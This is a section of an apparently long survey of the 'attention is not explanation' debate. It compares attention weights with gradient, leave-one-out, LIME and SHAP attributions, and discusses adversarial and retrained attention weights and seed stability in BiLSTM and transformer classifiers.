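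However, gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects on the output, so they can agree even about very small ones. If deleting "the" changes a prediction by 0.002 and deleting "of" changes it by 0.001, gradients may well rank the two words in the same order. Attention weights of 0.0002 and 0.0001 on the same words could be in either order with no practical difference. Jain and Wallace's comparison rules out noise that affects every method equally, but not noise that is mostly in the low attention weights.

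Their other reason was the averaging encoder. Its attention weights correlated with leave-one-out about 0.375 better than the BiLSTM's did, on the same texts. This does show that long texts don't force τ to be low. But the high correlation partly follows from the formulas. In the averaging encoder, a word affects the output only through its own hidden state, so with attention held fixed its gradient score is

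c · αₜ · |θ·∂hₜ/∂xₜ|

where c is the same for every word in the text. The attention weight αₜ is itself a factor of the score that Jain and Wallace compared it with. Leave-one-out has a similar factor, because deleting a word from the weighted average shifts that average in proportion to αₜ/(1 − αₜ). In a BiLSTM, a word can affect every hidden state, so the gradient score becomes a sum over all positions s:

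c · |Σₛ αₛ(θ·∂hₛ/∂xₜ)|

The word's own attention weight is now only one of many in the sum. This fits Jain and Wallace's hypothesis that the weak agreement arose because the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

A BiLSTM differs from the averaging encoder in more ways than mixing information across words, so the contrast between them doesn't prove the hypothesis. Changing the hidden states within one kind of model is a better test. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) trained BiLSTMs so that their hidden states pointed in more varied directions, and attention then correlated better with Integrated Gradients. This suggests that similar hidden states are at least part of the reason the correlation is weak.

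Jain and Wallace also thought that attention agreed better with the other measures when a few words strongly indicated the answer, as in texts from patients with diabetes. Their averages support this only in part. The average τ with leave-one-out was higher for tweets that mentioned a drug side effect (0.40) than for other tweets (0.29). But in the diabetes data, it was lower for patients with diabetes (0.38) than for the rest (0.44).

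Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't dispute the correlation experiments, so their reply left open Jain and Wallace's own suggestion that attention might match the other measures for only the top few words. Jain and Wallace hadn't tested this because it was unclear how many words to include, or how to correlate two lists of different words.

### Newer methods and a transformer

BiLSTMs were common text classifiers in 2019, but transformers have since replaced them in most uses. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on both, using Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM design and DistilBERT, a compressed version of the early transformer BERT. It compared explanations from LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

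Two of the datasets Neely and colleagues used contained film reviews. The other three contained pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide, depending on the dataset, whether one sentence followed from the other or whether two Quora questions were duplicates. They trained each model three times from different random starting points and explained 500 test examples from each dataset. Their averages exclude the agreement between Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients and between Deep-SHAP and DeepLIFT, because the methods in each pair are closely related.

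| Mean τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attention methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The BiLSTM result resembles Jain and Wallace's, because the other methods agreed moderately well with each other but less well with attention. In DistilBERT, however, attention rollout agreed with the other methods at least as well as they agreed with each other. Jain and Wallace's comparative argument depended on the other measures agreeing more with each other than with attention, which was not the case in this transformer.

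The correlations also varied with the task and the model. The BiLSTM's average τ across all methods, including attention, was 0.42 on film reviews and 0.23 on sentence pairs. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, but on short film reviews the τ between them was 0.81 for the BiLSTM and only 0.04 for DistilBERT. A report of "SHAP values" for a transformer is therefore incomplete unless it names the version used, which could change the whole ranking.

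Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT may come from unstable estimates. Grad-SHAP relies on random sampling, and although it is closely related to Integrated Gradients, the τ between them was only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT, compared with 0.65 to 0.97 on the BiLSTM. Unrelated methods can't be expected to agree much better than that. LIME's sample size is a less likely explanation, because Neely and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each text for both models, and on long film reviews the τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 for the BiLSTM but 0.11 for DistilBERT.

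Even for one model and one kind of text, τ also depends on which methods one compares with attention. For short film reviews and a BiLSTM nearly the same as Jain and Wallace's, Neely and colleagues found values of 0.11 to 0.14 between attention and the five other methods. Jain and Wallace had found 0.33 to 0.40 with gradients and leave-one-out.

### Tables, images and summaries

Krishna and colleagues extended the comparison beyond text but left out attention. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

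The tabular data described criminal defendants, with seven features each, and loan applicants, with twenty. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this split from the definitions. Suppose a linear model scores a defendant as 0.1·age + 2·priors, and the defendant is 40 years old with one prior offence. The gradients are 0.1 and 2, so prior offences rank first. Input × gradient gives 4 and 2, so age ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because gradients compare the effects of one more year and one more offence, while input × gradient divides up this defendant's score.

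Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways. That may be true, but methods can also disagree when neither is wrong, as in the linear example. Sarpong and Commey regard disagreement between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP as another such case, and advise users to check first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.

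The methods disagreed more on the loan applicants than on the defendants, and most on text. Krishna and colleagues applied them to an LSTM that classified news sentences and compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank. This measure can exaggerate disagreement, because moving one word from first place to last shifts all the others and brings it to zero. Overlap was higher when rank was ignored. Plain gradients and input × gradient shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

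For images, agreement varied with what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches of neighbouring pixels, and their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Because both the methods and the feature size changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less on tables and text, so their similarity as methods can't fully explain the 0.90.

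Scoring larger units may also improve agreement in text. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) scored whole sentences instead of words. It used attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (another name for Grad-SHAP) to explain summaries by two transformers, BART and PEGASUS, which each summarized 500 news articles. On the BBC articles that BART summarized, attention and DeepLIFT had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, the highest of any pair. LIME was the outlier, correlating at 0.10 with attention and 0.15 with Gradient SHAP. Attention was not the outlier for the longer articles that PEGASUS summarized either, and its highest correlation there was 0.44, with Gradient SHAP.

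Aswani and Shetty also tried to reduce the disagreement. They grouped the sentences of each article by meaning, explained each group separately, and averaged the results. With k = 4, the overlap between attention and Gradient SHAP on the longer articles rose from 0.33 to 0.67. They took the higher overlap as support for their approach, but smaller groups raise the overlap by chance alone. Two random choices of four sentences share 20% on average when there are 20 sentences, and 50% when there are eight. The rank correlations, which don't have this problem, didn't improve overall, and the one between attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Grouping probably made the test easier rather than making the methods more alike.

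### Studies from 2026

Low agreement extends beyond the models of 2019 to 2022. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares explanations of a newer transformer that sorts medical abstracts into categories without specific training for the task. Average agreement was 0.31 between SHAP and LIME, 0.30 between input × gradient and attention × gradient (which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient), and 0.19 between SHAP and attention × gradient. As in the earlier studies, methods that worked in similar ways agreed better. Disagreement was also higher for ambiguous abstracts, so the paper proposes using it as a warning that the model is uncertain. DeBERTa-v3 is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots, so these figures may not apply to them.

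Other recent work measures the importance of a model's internal features rather than of words. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranks 116 such features by their importance for judging the sentiment of film reviews. It reports Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a second gradient method. The weights of a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the features, had almost no correlation with any of them (0.04 at most). As with attention in a BiLSTM, numbers read directly from inside the model gave a very different ranking from methods that trace effects on the output.

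*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that attention weights are close to arbitrary. The paper compares 16 language models from six families on 100 documents, measuring how much attention each token receives overall. A model's attention scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of the other models, compared with 0.03 when the documents didn't match. For three gradient-based scores, the correlation with the consensus was 0.66 to 0.78. Attention therefore picks up something stable about a text, more consistently across models than gradients do. But these correlations measure agreement between models, not between methods. If every model attends heavily to the same punctuation marks, their attention scores will match whether or not those marks affect any prediction.

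### Whether agreement can show that an explanation is good

After 2019, several researchers used agreement with other methods to evaluate new ones. Mohankumar and colleagues cited their attention weights' higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as evidence that the weights were more faithful. Abnar and Zuidema supported attention flow by showing that it correlated better with deletion scores than raw attention did. Meister and colleagues (2021) found that making attention sparser, with more weights near zero, reduced its agreement with other methods. They took this as evidence against the idea that sparse attention is easier to interpret.

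Neely and colleagues called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and argued against it. If agreement were the standard, their results would imply that at most one of the methods was near the ideal for DistilBERT, with no way to tell which. They thought it more likely that the standard was wrong. A ranking of words captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, when two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, there may be no right answer about which matters more.

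In an example from their longer 2022 paper, most of the methods highlighted "technically" as important in a film review, and their heat maps looked much alike, yet the average τ was 0.01. Similar explanations can therefore get a low τ, as the ten-token example also showed. The natural remedy would be to compare only the top k words, but Neely and colleagues object that there is no systematic way to choose k for different models and texts. They also point out that Krishna and colleagues found widespread disagreement whether k was fixed or varied with the length of the text.

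Neely and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations and got similar results, which is a better reply to the worry about τ. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so a few high-scoring words can outweigh many unimportant ones. The low correlations are therefore probably not due only to shuffled lower ranks, although the "technically" example shows that a low τ for a single text may be due only to them.

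The 2021 paper partly argues against a stronger claim than Jain and Wallace made. It attributes to them the view that faithful methods must agree closely with others, but they relied on gradients and leave-one-out agreeing better with each other than with attention, without treating either as the truth. This is a reasonable way to raise doubts about a method, much as two thermometers that agree cast doubt on a third that differs.

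Disagreement can also prove something, provided that there is one ideal ranking. If two methods have a Kendall correlation of τ with each other, at least one of them can have a correlation of no more than

(1 + τ)/2

with any third ranking, including the ideal one. This holds because every pair that the two methods order oppositely must be wrong in one of them. For a τ of 0.11, the limit is about 0.55. So for two methods that agree as poorly as the average pair on DistilBERT, at least one must be well short of the ideal, whatever the ideal is. But the calculation doesn't identify which one, and both could still be moderately close to it.

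High agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is correct. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a τ of 0.97 on short film reviews with the BiLSTM, mainly because they do almost the same calculation. Both use the padding token as a baseline, so if it was a poor choice, both would be wrong in the same way. Agreement is better evidence when methods work differently but are meant to measure the same thing. Gradients and leave-one-out meet these conditions only partly, and in DistilBERT the methods agreed too little to serve as a standard.

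The defence therefore holds for the doubts that Jain and Wallace raised about BiLSTMs, but not for later uses of τ as a score to maximise. A designer could raise an attention method's τ with Integrated Gradients by making the method imitate Integrated Gradients, but it would then have the same faults as Integrated Gradients.

Neely and colleagues allow an exception when the correct ranking is known, as in datasets that Yalcin and colleagues (2021) built for the purpose. They also think that agreement can be informative in other ways, such as by showing that two versions of SHAP aren't interchangeable. Their 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests from other researchers, such as Atanasova and colleagues (2020), for evaluating explanations.

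In their 2022 paper, Neely and colleagues now suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. This could help a content moderator who needs a readable explanation of why a model flagged a post. The 2021 advice was better for testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a match with human intuition shows only that the explanation is plausible.

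## Replacing attention weights in a trained model

A correlation between attention and another method is only as informative as the other method. Jain and Wallace avoided this problem in two further experiments by changing the attention weights to see whether a model would have made a different prediction if it had attended to different words.

In both experiments, Jain and Wallace ran a trained model's encoder on a test text and kept the hidden states. They then overwrote the attention weights and recalculated only the weighted average and the prediction, so any change in the output came from the attention weights.

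### Shuffling the weights

In the simpler experiment, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, so a weight of 0.6 on "waste" might end up on "minutes". They measured how much each shuffle changed the prediction, using total variation distance (TVD), and took the median. With two classes, TVD is the change in the probability of either class, so a median of 0.006 means that at least half the shuffles changed the probability by 0.6 percentage points or less.

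If a prediction depends on one heavily weighted word, moving that weight to another word should change the prediction a lot. This sometimes happened, but in many texts shuffling the weights made little difference even though one word had a large weight.

This is possible because the classifier's output depends on Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ), a weighted average of the values θ·hₜ across positions. If those values are all about −5, the average is about −5 whatever the weights are. The shuffling test therefore measures how similar the hidden states are, as well as whether attention matters. But if the hidden states are that similar, it is still wrong to tell a user that the model made its prediction because of where it attended.

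### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles show what typically happens when the weights change. Jain and Wallace also looked for the most extreme case. For each text, they searched for "adversarial" weights α̃ that were as different as possible from the original weights α but gave nearly the same prediction:

maximize JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

Jain and Wallace set the limit ε to 0.01 for text classification. For question answering they used 0.05, because small changes spread over many possible answers can add up to a larger TVD. For each text, they searched for several sets of weights, favouring sets that differed from the original weights and from one another. They then recorded the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights among the sets whose TVD was within ε.

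The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is zero when they are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. If a model puts all its attention on one word and the alternative weights move half of it to another, the JSD is about 0.22.

Their main example is a review by someone who thought about leaving the cinema after 15 minutes and called the film a waste of time. The model gave it a score of 0.01, a near-certain prediction that the review was negative. Its attention weights highlighted "waste", as most people would expect. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

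Many other texts had alternatives close to the 0.69 maximum. Such alternatives were somewhat harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word, but every dataset had texts with both a large attention weight and a very different alternative. Jain and colleagues repeated both experiments on their hospital notes and found that most predictions stayed the same.

### The diabetes exception

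The main exception was identifying patients with diabetes from their discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only alternative weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, and that the prediction falls if they get too little attention weight.

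To see how this would limit the search, suppose a summary mentions insulin once, and θ·hₜ is 4 at that word and −1 everywhere else. If the word has an attention weight of 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5, which gives a probability of 0.97. Moving all the attention to other words would lower the probability to 0.27. To stay within 0.01 of the original prediction, the weight on "insulin" can't fall below about 0.84.

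When the model predicted no diabetes, very different alternative attention weights were easy to find, probably because no particular word in such a summary shows that the patient doesn't have diabetes. The weights still have to sum to one, so a heat map will highlight some words even if none of them mattered.

### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations. Their argument from these two experiments relies on several premises:

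- If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. This is the exclusivity requirement.
- For many texts, very different weights lead to almost the same prediction.
- The replacement weights are as plausible an explanation as the original ones.
- The two explanations conflict. Jain and Wallace write that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.
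- The models and tasks they tested are typical enough to support a conclusion about standard attention.

Only the claim that such weights exist is a direct experimental result, and it has held up. Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe later gave a joint talk about the dispute, and their slides, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), list among their points of agreement that both sides' searches found alternative weights, with varying success. The dispute was mostly about the other premises.

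### Whether the replacement weights are a rival explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected the replacement weights because they didn't come from the attention component, which had been trained together with the rest of the model. People thought attention might explain predictions because the model had learned which words to attend to. Jain and Wallace removed this connection by overwriting the weights. They showed that the final layer would give the same answer with weights that favoured "was", but not that any trained model would produce those weights.

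This objection refutes the premise that the replacement weights are an equally plausible explanation. Unlike the original weights, the replacements describe a calculation that the model didn't perform. Jain and Wallace partly concede this in the revised version of their paper, where they note that the model's attention component might assign the adversarial weights a low likelihood.

The experiments are still relevant to a different claim, that the model classified the review as negative *because* it attended to "waste". This suggests that the prediction would have changed if the model had attended to something else. One can test that by changing only the weights, even to values the model would never produce itself. The prediction for the film review didn't change.

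Wiegreffe and Pinter first made their case in a 2019 blog post, and Jain responded with another. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's summary of the exchange, Jain agreed that the whole attention component, not a single heat map, was the right thing to study, but asked why researchers then kept presenting heat maps of a few examples as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection doesn't resolve this, because defending the component as a whole doesn't justify reading reasons from its output for one text. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, and according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the revision addressed some of the issues they had raised.

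### Whether "waste" and "was" conflict

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to exclusivity, that attention is only one explanation of a prediction, applies here too. The final layer can combine hidden states in many ways to reach the same prediction, but the trained model uses only one of them. The blog reply agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes and raised the question of whether attention shows which one the model used.

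When either of two words is enough for a negative prediction, moving the attention from one to the other doesn't change it. The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the attention weights didn't affect the prediction. The exclusivity requirement is therefore reasonable only if the heat map is meant to show that the prediction would have been different without the highlighted word.

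The model that classified the film review is a BiLSTM, so its hidden state at "was" may already contain information from "waste". If it does, both sets of weights could lead to a negative prediction because of "waste", and they wouldn't conflict. This weakens Jain and Wallace's claim that the two can't both be responsible, but a reader of the second heat map would still wrongly conclude that "was" mattered. The blog reply similarly questioned why anyone would expect the weights to identify input words after the encoder had mixed them together.

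### How much freedom the search had

Wiegreffe and Pinter weren't surprised that the search succeeded. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one number, the two-class prediction, to match. Jain and Wallace also ran a separate search for each text, so the replacement weights didn't have to follow a rule that worked for other texts.

The arithmetic supports this objection. A weighted average always lies between the highest and lowest values, so weights on at most two positions can reproduce it. If the original average is −5, for example, a weight of 0.5 on each of two positions with values of −7 and −3 gives the same result. A long review usually contains many such pairs. The search fails only when the other positions can't reproduce the average without the word that had most of the attention, as in the insulin example.

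The limit of 0.01 also allows large changes in the weighted average when the model is very confident. For the film review, any score from 0 to 0.02 was acceptable. A score of 0.02 corresponds to a weighted average of about −3.9, so new weights could produce an average of −4, −10 or −40 and the search would still treat the prediction as unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had more effect on the CNN question-answering task, where the model has many possible answers and so more numbers in its output have to stay the same. They also note that in the published question-answering examples, the adversarial weights selected another occurrence of the correct word. In one example, the question is where Sandra is, and both John and Sandra travel to the garden in the story. Moving attention from one "garden" to the other changes the explanation much less than moving it from "waste"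 to "was", but JSD does not distinguish between the two moves.

Their remaining objection was that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for normal variation. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point also changes its attention weights, and without knowing by how much, one can't say whether a JSD of 0.4 is unusual. A JSD close to 0.69 is large, because 0.69 is the maximum. But if ordinary retraining produced differences nearly as large, the adversarial weights would reveal little that the retrained models hadn't.

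### Replacing attention with a fixed rule

In one experiment on hospital notes, Jain and colleagues constrained the replacement weights much more tightly. They trained a logistic regression to make the same predictions from the words in the notes. It gives each word a single coefficient, used in every patient's notes, that indicates how strongly the word counts for or against the outcome. They converted the absolute values of these coefficients into positive weights that sum to one, and used them in the BiLSTM in place of its own attention.

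They replaced the attention weights in a trained model with fixed weights, and also trained a new model with the fixed weights from the start. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where a perfect score is 1 rather than 100.

| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Weights replaced after training | Fixed weights during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
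| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Diagnosing 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Replacing the weights after training reduced performance by at most 0.05, and it slightly improved the results for knee surgery. Jain and colleagues found that the new weights could differ considerably from the learned ones. One rule supplied all the weights, so the result can't be due to a separate search for each text. The objection about detaching attention from the rest of the model also applies less to the models trained with fixed weights, because their other layers had adapted to those weights.

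However, logistic regression coefficients are a sensible measure of which words matter, so the experiment shows that two reasonable ways of weighting words can work about equally well, not that any weights would do. In addition, the area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients by risk overall, so two versions with the same score can still give individual patients different predictions.

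### Removing attention weights

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set some weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one, rather than moving weights to other words. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Like Jain and Wallace, they left the hidden states unchanged. They tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states by importance, which is an easier test to pass than one of whether it ranks the original words.

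Serrano and Smith used product and restaurant reviews, film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten classes per dataset. Some of their models applied attention to all the words in a text. Others applied it to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. For this second design, Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights. They combined each design with a recurrent encoder that reads the whole text, a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby words, or no encoder, which made 24 models across the four datasets.

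Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two items had nearly equal weights. This is evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

Serrano and Smith also counted how often a removal changed the predicted class. For sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, the prediction stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts whether they removed the top sentence or a random one. This surprised them because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They think redundancy is partly why, since a question about sports may mention the subject in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. If so, the unchanged prediction isn't evidence that attention ranked the sentences wrongly.

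To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, from highest ranked to lowest, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with two other rankings, one by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one by the product of that gradient and the weight.

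Ranking items by attention often worked better than the random order but worse than ranking them by gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention to change the class in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of those models, it needed fewer in over half of all texts. However, in 14 of the 24 models, removing attention's top item changed the class more often than removing the gradient's top item did.

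The gradient has an advantage in this test because it has a sign. Suppose a review has three sentences and the model calls it positive if the weighted average is above zero:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Value of θ·hₜ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The total is 0.2, so the prediction is positive. Attention ranks sentence A highest, but A counts against the prediction, so removing it makes the model more confident. The gradient ranks B highest, and removing B alone makes the prediction negative. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could instead expect attention to identify the items that most strongly push the model towards any class. Their test is fair if readers take a heat map to show the reasons for the predicted class, as people often do.

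This evidence is less vulnerable to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections than the adversarial search is. Serrano and Smith also changed the weights by hand, but they did so for every ranking they compared, and they didn't assume that a prediction has only one explanation. They also couldn't design the new weights for each text, because the rankings determined which weights to remove.

With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the attention weights before the predicted class changed, even in texts of hundreds of words. They had to remove far fewer with convolutional encoders and fewer still with no encoder, where attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They conclude that recurrent encoders spread information from a few informative words across many hidden states. They suggest this might partly explain why the predictions in Jain and Wallace's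 experiments changed so little.

Jain and Wallace likewise found that attention behaved better with their simple averaging encoder. Together with the diabetes results, this is evidence that no single conclusion fits all standard attention. Jain and Wallace tested only a few kinds of attention and no translation tasks, and said that other designs might give different results. Jain and Wiegreffe later held that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions.

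### Whether anyone can intervene on attention

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) accept Jain and Wallace's conclusion but not their method, arguing that neither the replacement nor the removal experiments could show what attention causes.

They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which one factor explains another only if changing the first would change the second. Testing this requires a *surgical* intervention, which changes the first factor while holding the other relevant ones constant. If A affects C both directly and through B, for example, one has to keep B fixed to find out how A affects C directly.

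Grimsley and colleagues think that changing attention weights doesn't meet this condition, because the weights depend on a long series of calculations in earlier layers. The relevant system is therefore the whole network, not just its attention layer. They conclude that attention weights alone can't provide a causal explanation and recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

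This conclusion seems too strong for the classifiers in these experiments. The example with A, B and C requires changing the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Overwriting the weights disconnects them from the calculations that normally determine them, but ordinary experiments do the same. In a drug trial, researchers assign the treatment at random so that it doesn't depend on patients' usual reasons for taking it.

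Their paper also makes a more convincing point. If unfamiliar weights produce the same prediction, they may reflect another real relationship between the text and the output, so a surprising explanation isn't necessarily wrong. For example, the hidden state at "was" may have contained enough information to classify the review, even though highlighting that word looks absurd.

Their worry about holding other factors constant also applies more strongly to a transformer. Changing the attention weights in an early layer changes the hidden states in later layers, and usually their attention weights too. A researcher can let those changes happen and measure the total effect, or restore the later attention weights to their original values and measure the effect that remains. These are different causal questions, and their answers can differ for the same prediction.

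## Retraining the model: Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that no trained model produced Jain and Wallace's replacement weights, so they trained new models. They kept the same BiLSTM design and used six of the two-class datasets: short film reviews (SST), long film reviews (IMDB), two collections of news texts, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for identifying patients with diabetes and the other for telling chronic from acute anemia.

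In a talk about the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter listed what they would expect if attention explained predictions faithfully. A model should need attention to perform well, its attention should be hard to change without changing its predictions, and the attention weights should be useful to a model that sees each word out of context. They tested all three expectations and also measured how much the weights vary when the same model is trained again.

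### Uniform weights

To test whether the models needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each that gave every hidden state the same weight, then compared F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
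| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter commented on the two news datasets that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and left both out of their other tests. If uniform weights work about as well as learned ones, it is unsurprising that shuffled or adversarial weights do too. Jain and Wallace's results on those datasets therefore can't show whether attention explains predictions in tasks that require it.

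Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case, although its loss was hardly larger than the loss on 20 Newsgroups. Differences this small may be noise. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained ten BiLSTMs per dataset from different random starting points, and accuracy on SST had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. (This is Rishabh Jain, not the Sarthak Jain of the dispute.)

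The comparison is better evidence about the task than about any one model, because a model trained with uniform weights can compensate by learning different values of θ·hₜ. A model with learned attention may therefore depend on its weights even if another model works without them. The news datasets still matter to anyone who shows heat maps to users, because a developer could easily display attention from an AG News classifier without checking whether the classifier needed it.

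Researchers have since run similar comparisons on transformers. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) took pretrained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models and replaced each head's attention matrix with a constant matrix, its average over many texts. They trained only a small classifier on top. Performance fell by 8% on average over six tasks. For the smaller RoBERTa model, accuracy on film reviews fell from 0.91 to 0.87, but the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

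A constant matrix would give almost the same heat map for every text of the same length, so a loss of 8% weakens the case for reading a model's reasons from such maps. But these matrices weren't uniform. In about 90% of them, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, so the models kept much of what attention normally does. Hassid and colleagues also found that better models lost more, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger ones.

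In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), Dong, Noci and colleagues went further and trained transformers whose attention was random and fixed from the start. On Yelp reviews, such a model classified sentiment with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a standard transformer. But when the task was to look up the value paired with a given key in a list, it scored 11.2%, compared with 100% for the standard transformer. So for transformers too, sentiment classification, which supplied much of the evidence in the 2019 dispute, is a poor test of what attention contributes.

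### Eight random seeds

To measure the normal variation that Jain and Wallace had left out, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, among other things. For each test text, they compared the new models' attention weights with the original model's.

The weights were surprisingly similar from seed to seed on SST, but on Diabetes they varied widely for patients without the disease. Again, this may be because no word marks the absence of diabetes, so nothing in training favors one word over another. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different weights for the same patients, which is less impressive if retraining alone produces large differences.

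Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested this explanation on a transformer. They wrote ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other, and fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa with different seeds. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the input words. Explanations from different copies were almost identical. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, an explanation's average correlation with the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. This is still far above the value for random explanations, which is near 0, but the sentences were very short, and a model has many more words to choose from in a discharge summary.

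Other studies agree that explanations vary with the seed, but not on how much. Madhyastha and Jain found that 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they found attention least stable on Diabetes and much more stable on SST. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a simpler recurrent network and found attention on SST unstable. The different encoder may explain the disagreement, in which case the stability on SST came from using BiLSTMs rather than from the dataset.

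Transformer studies often compare two explanations by taking the top quarter of the tokens in each and dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. Two random choices would score about 14%. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found average overlaps of 68% for plain gradients, 65% for Kernel SHAP and 56% for Integrated Gradients. They restarted only the layers above a pretrained encoder, so training the whole model from scratch might well have lowered the overlap. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports overlaps of 33% to 44% for a form of attention score between four versions of a transformer classifier. By contrast, *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that restarting the fine-tuning had a limited effect on its relevance scores, which changed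 more in long sentences than in short ones.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares ten BERT models that differ only in their initial parameters. ALTI, a method that tracks how the layers mix information from different tokens, gave more consistent explanations across these models than gradient methods did.

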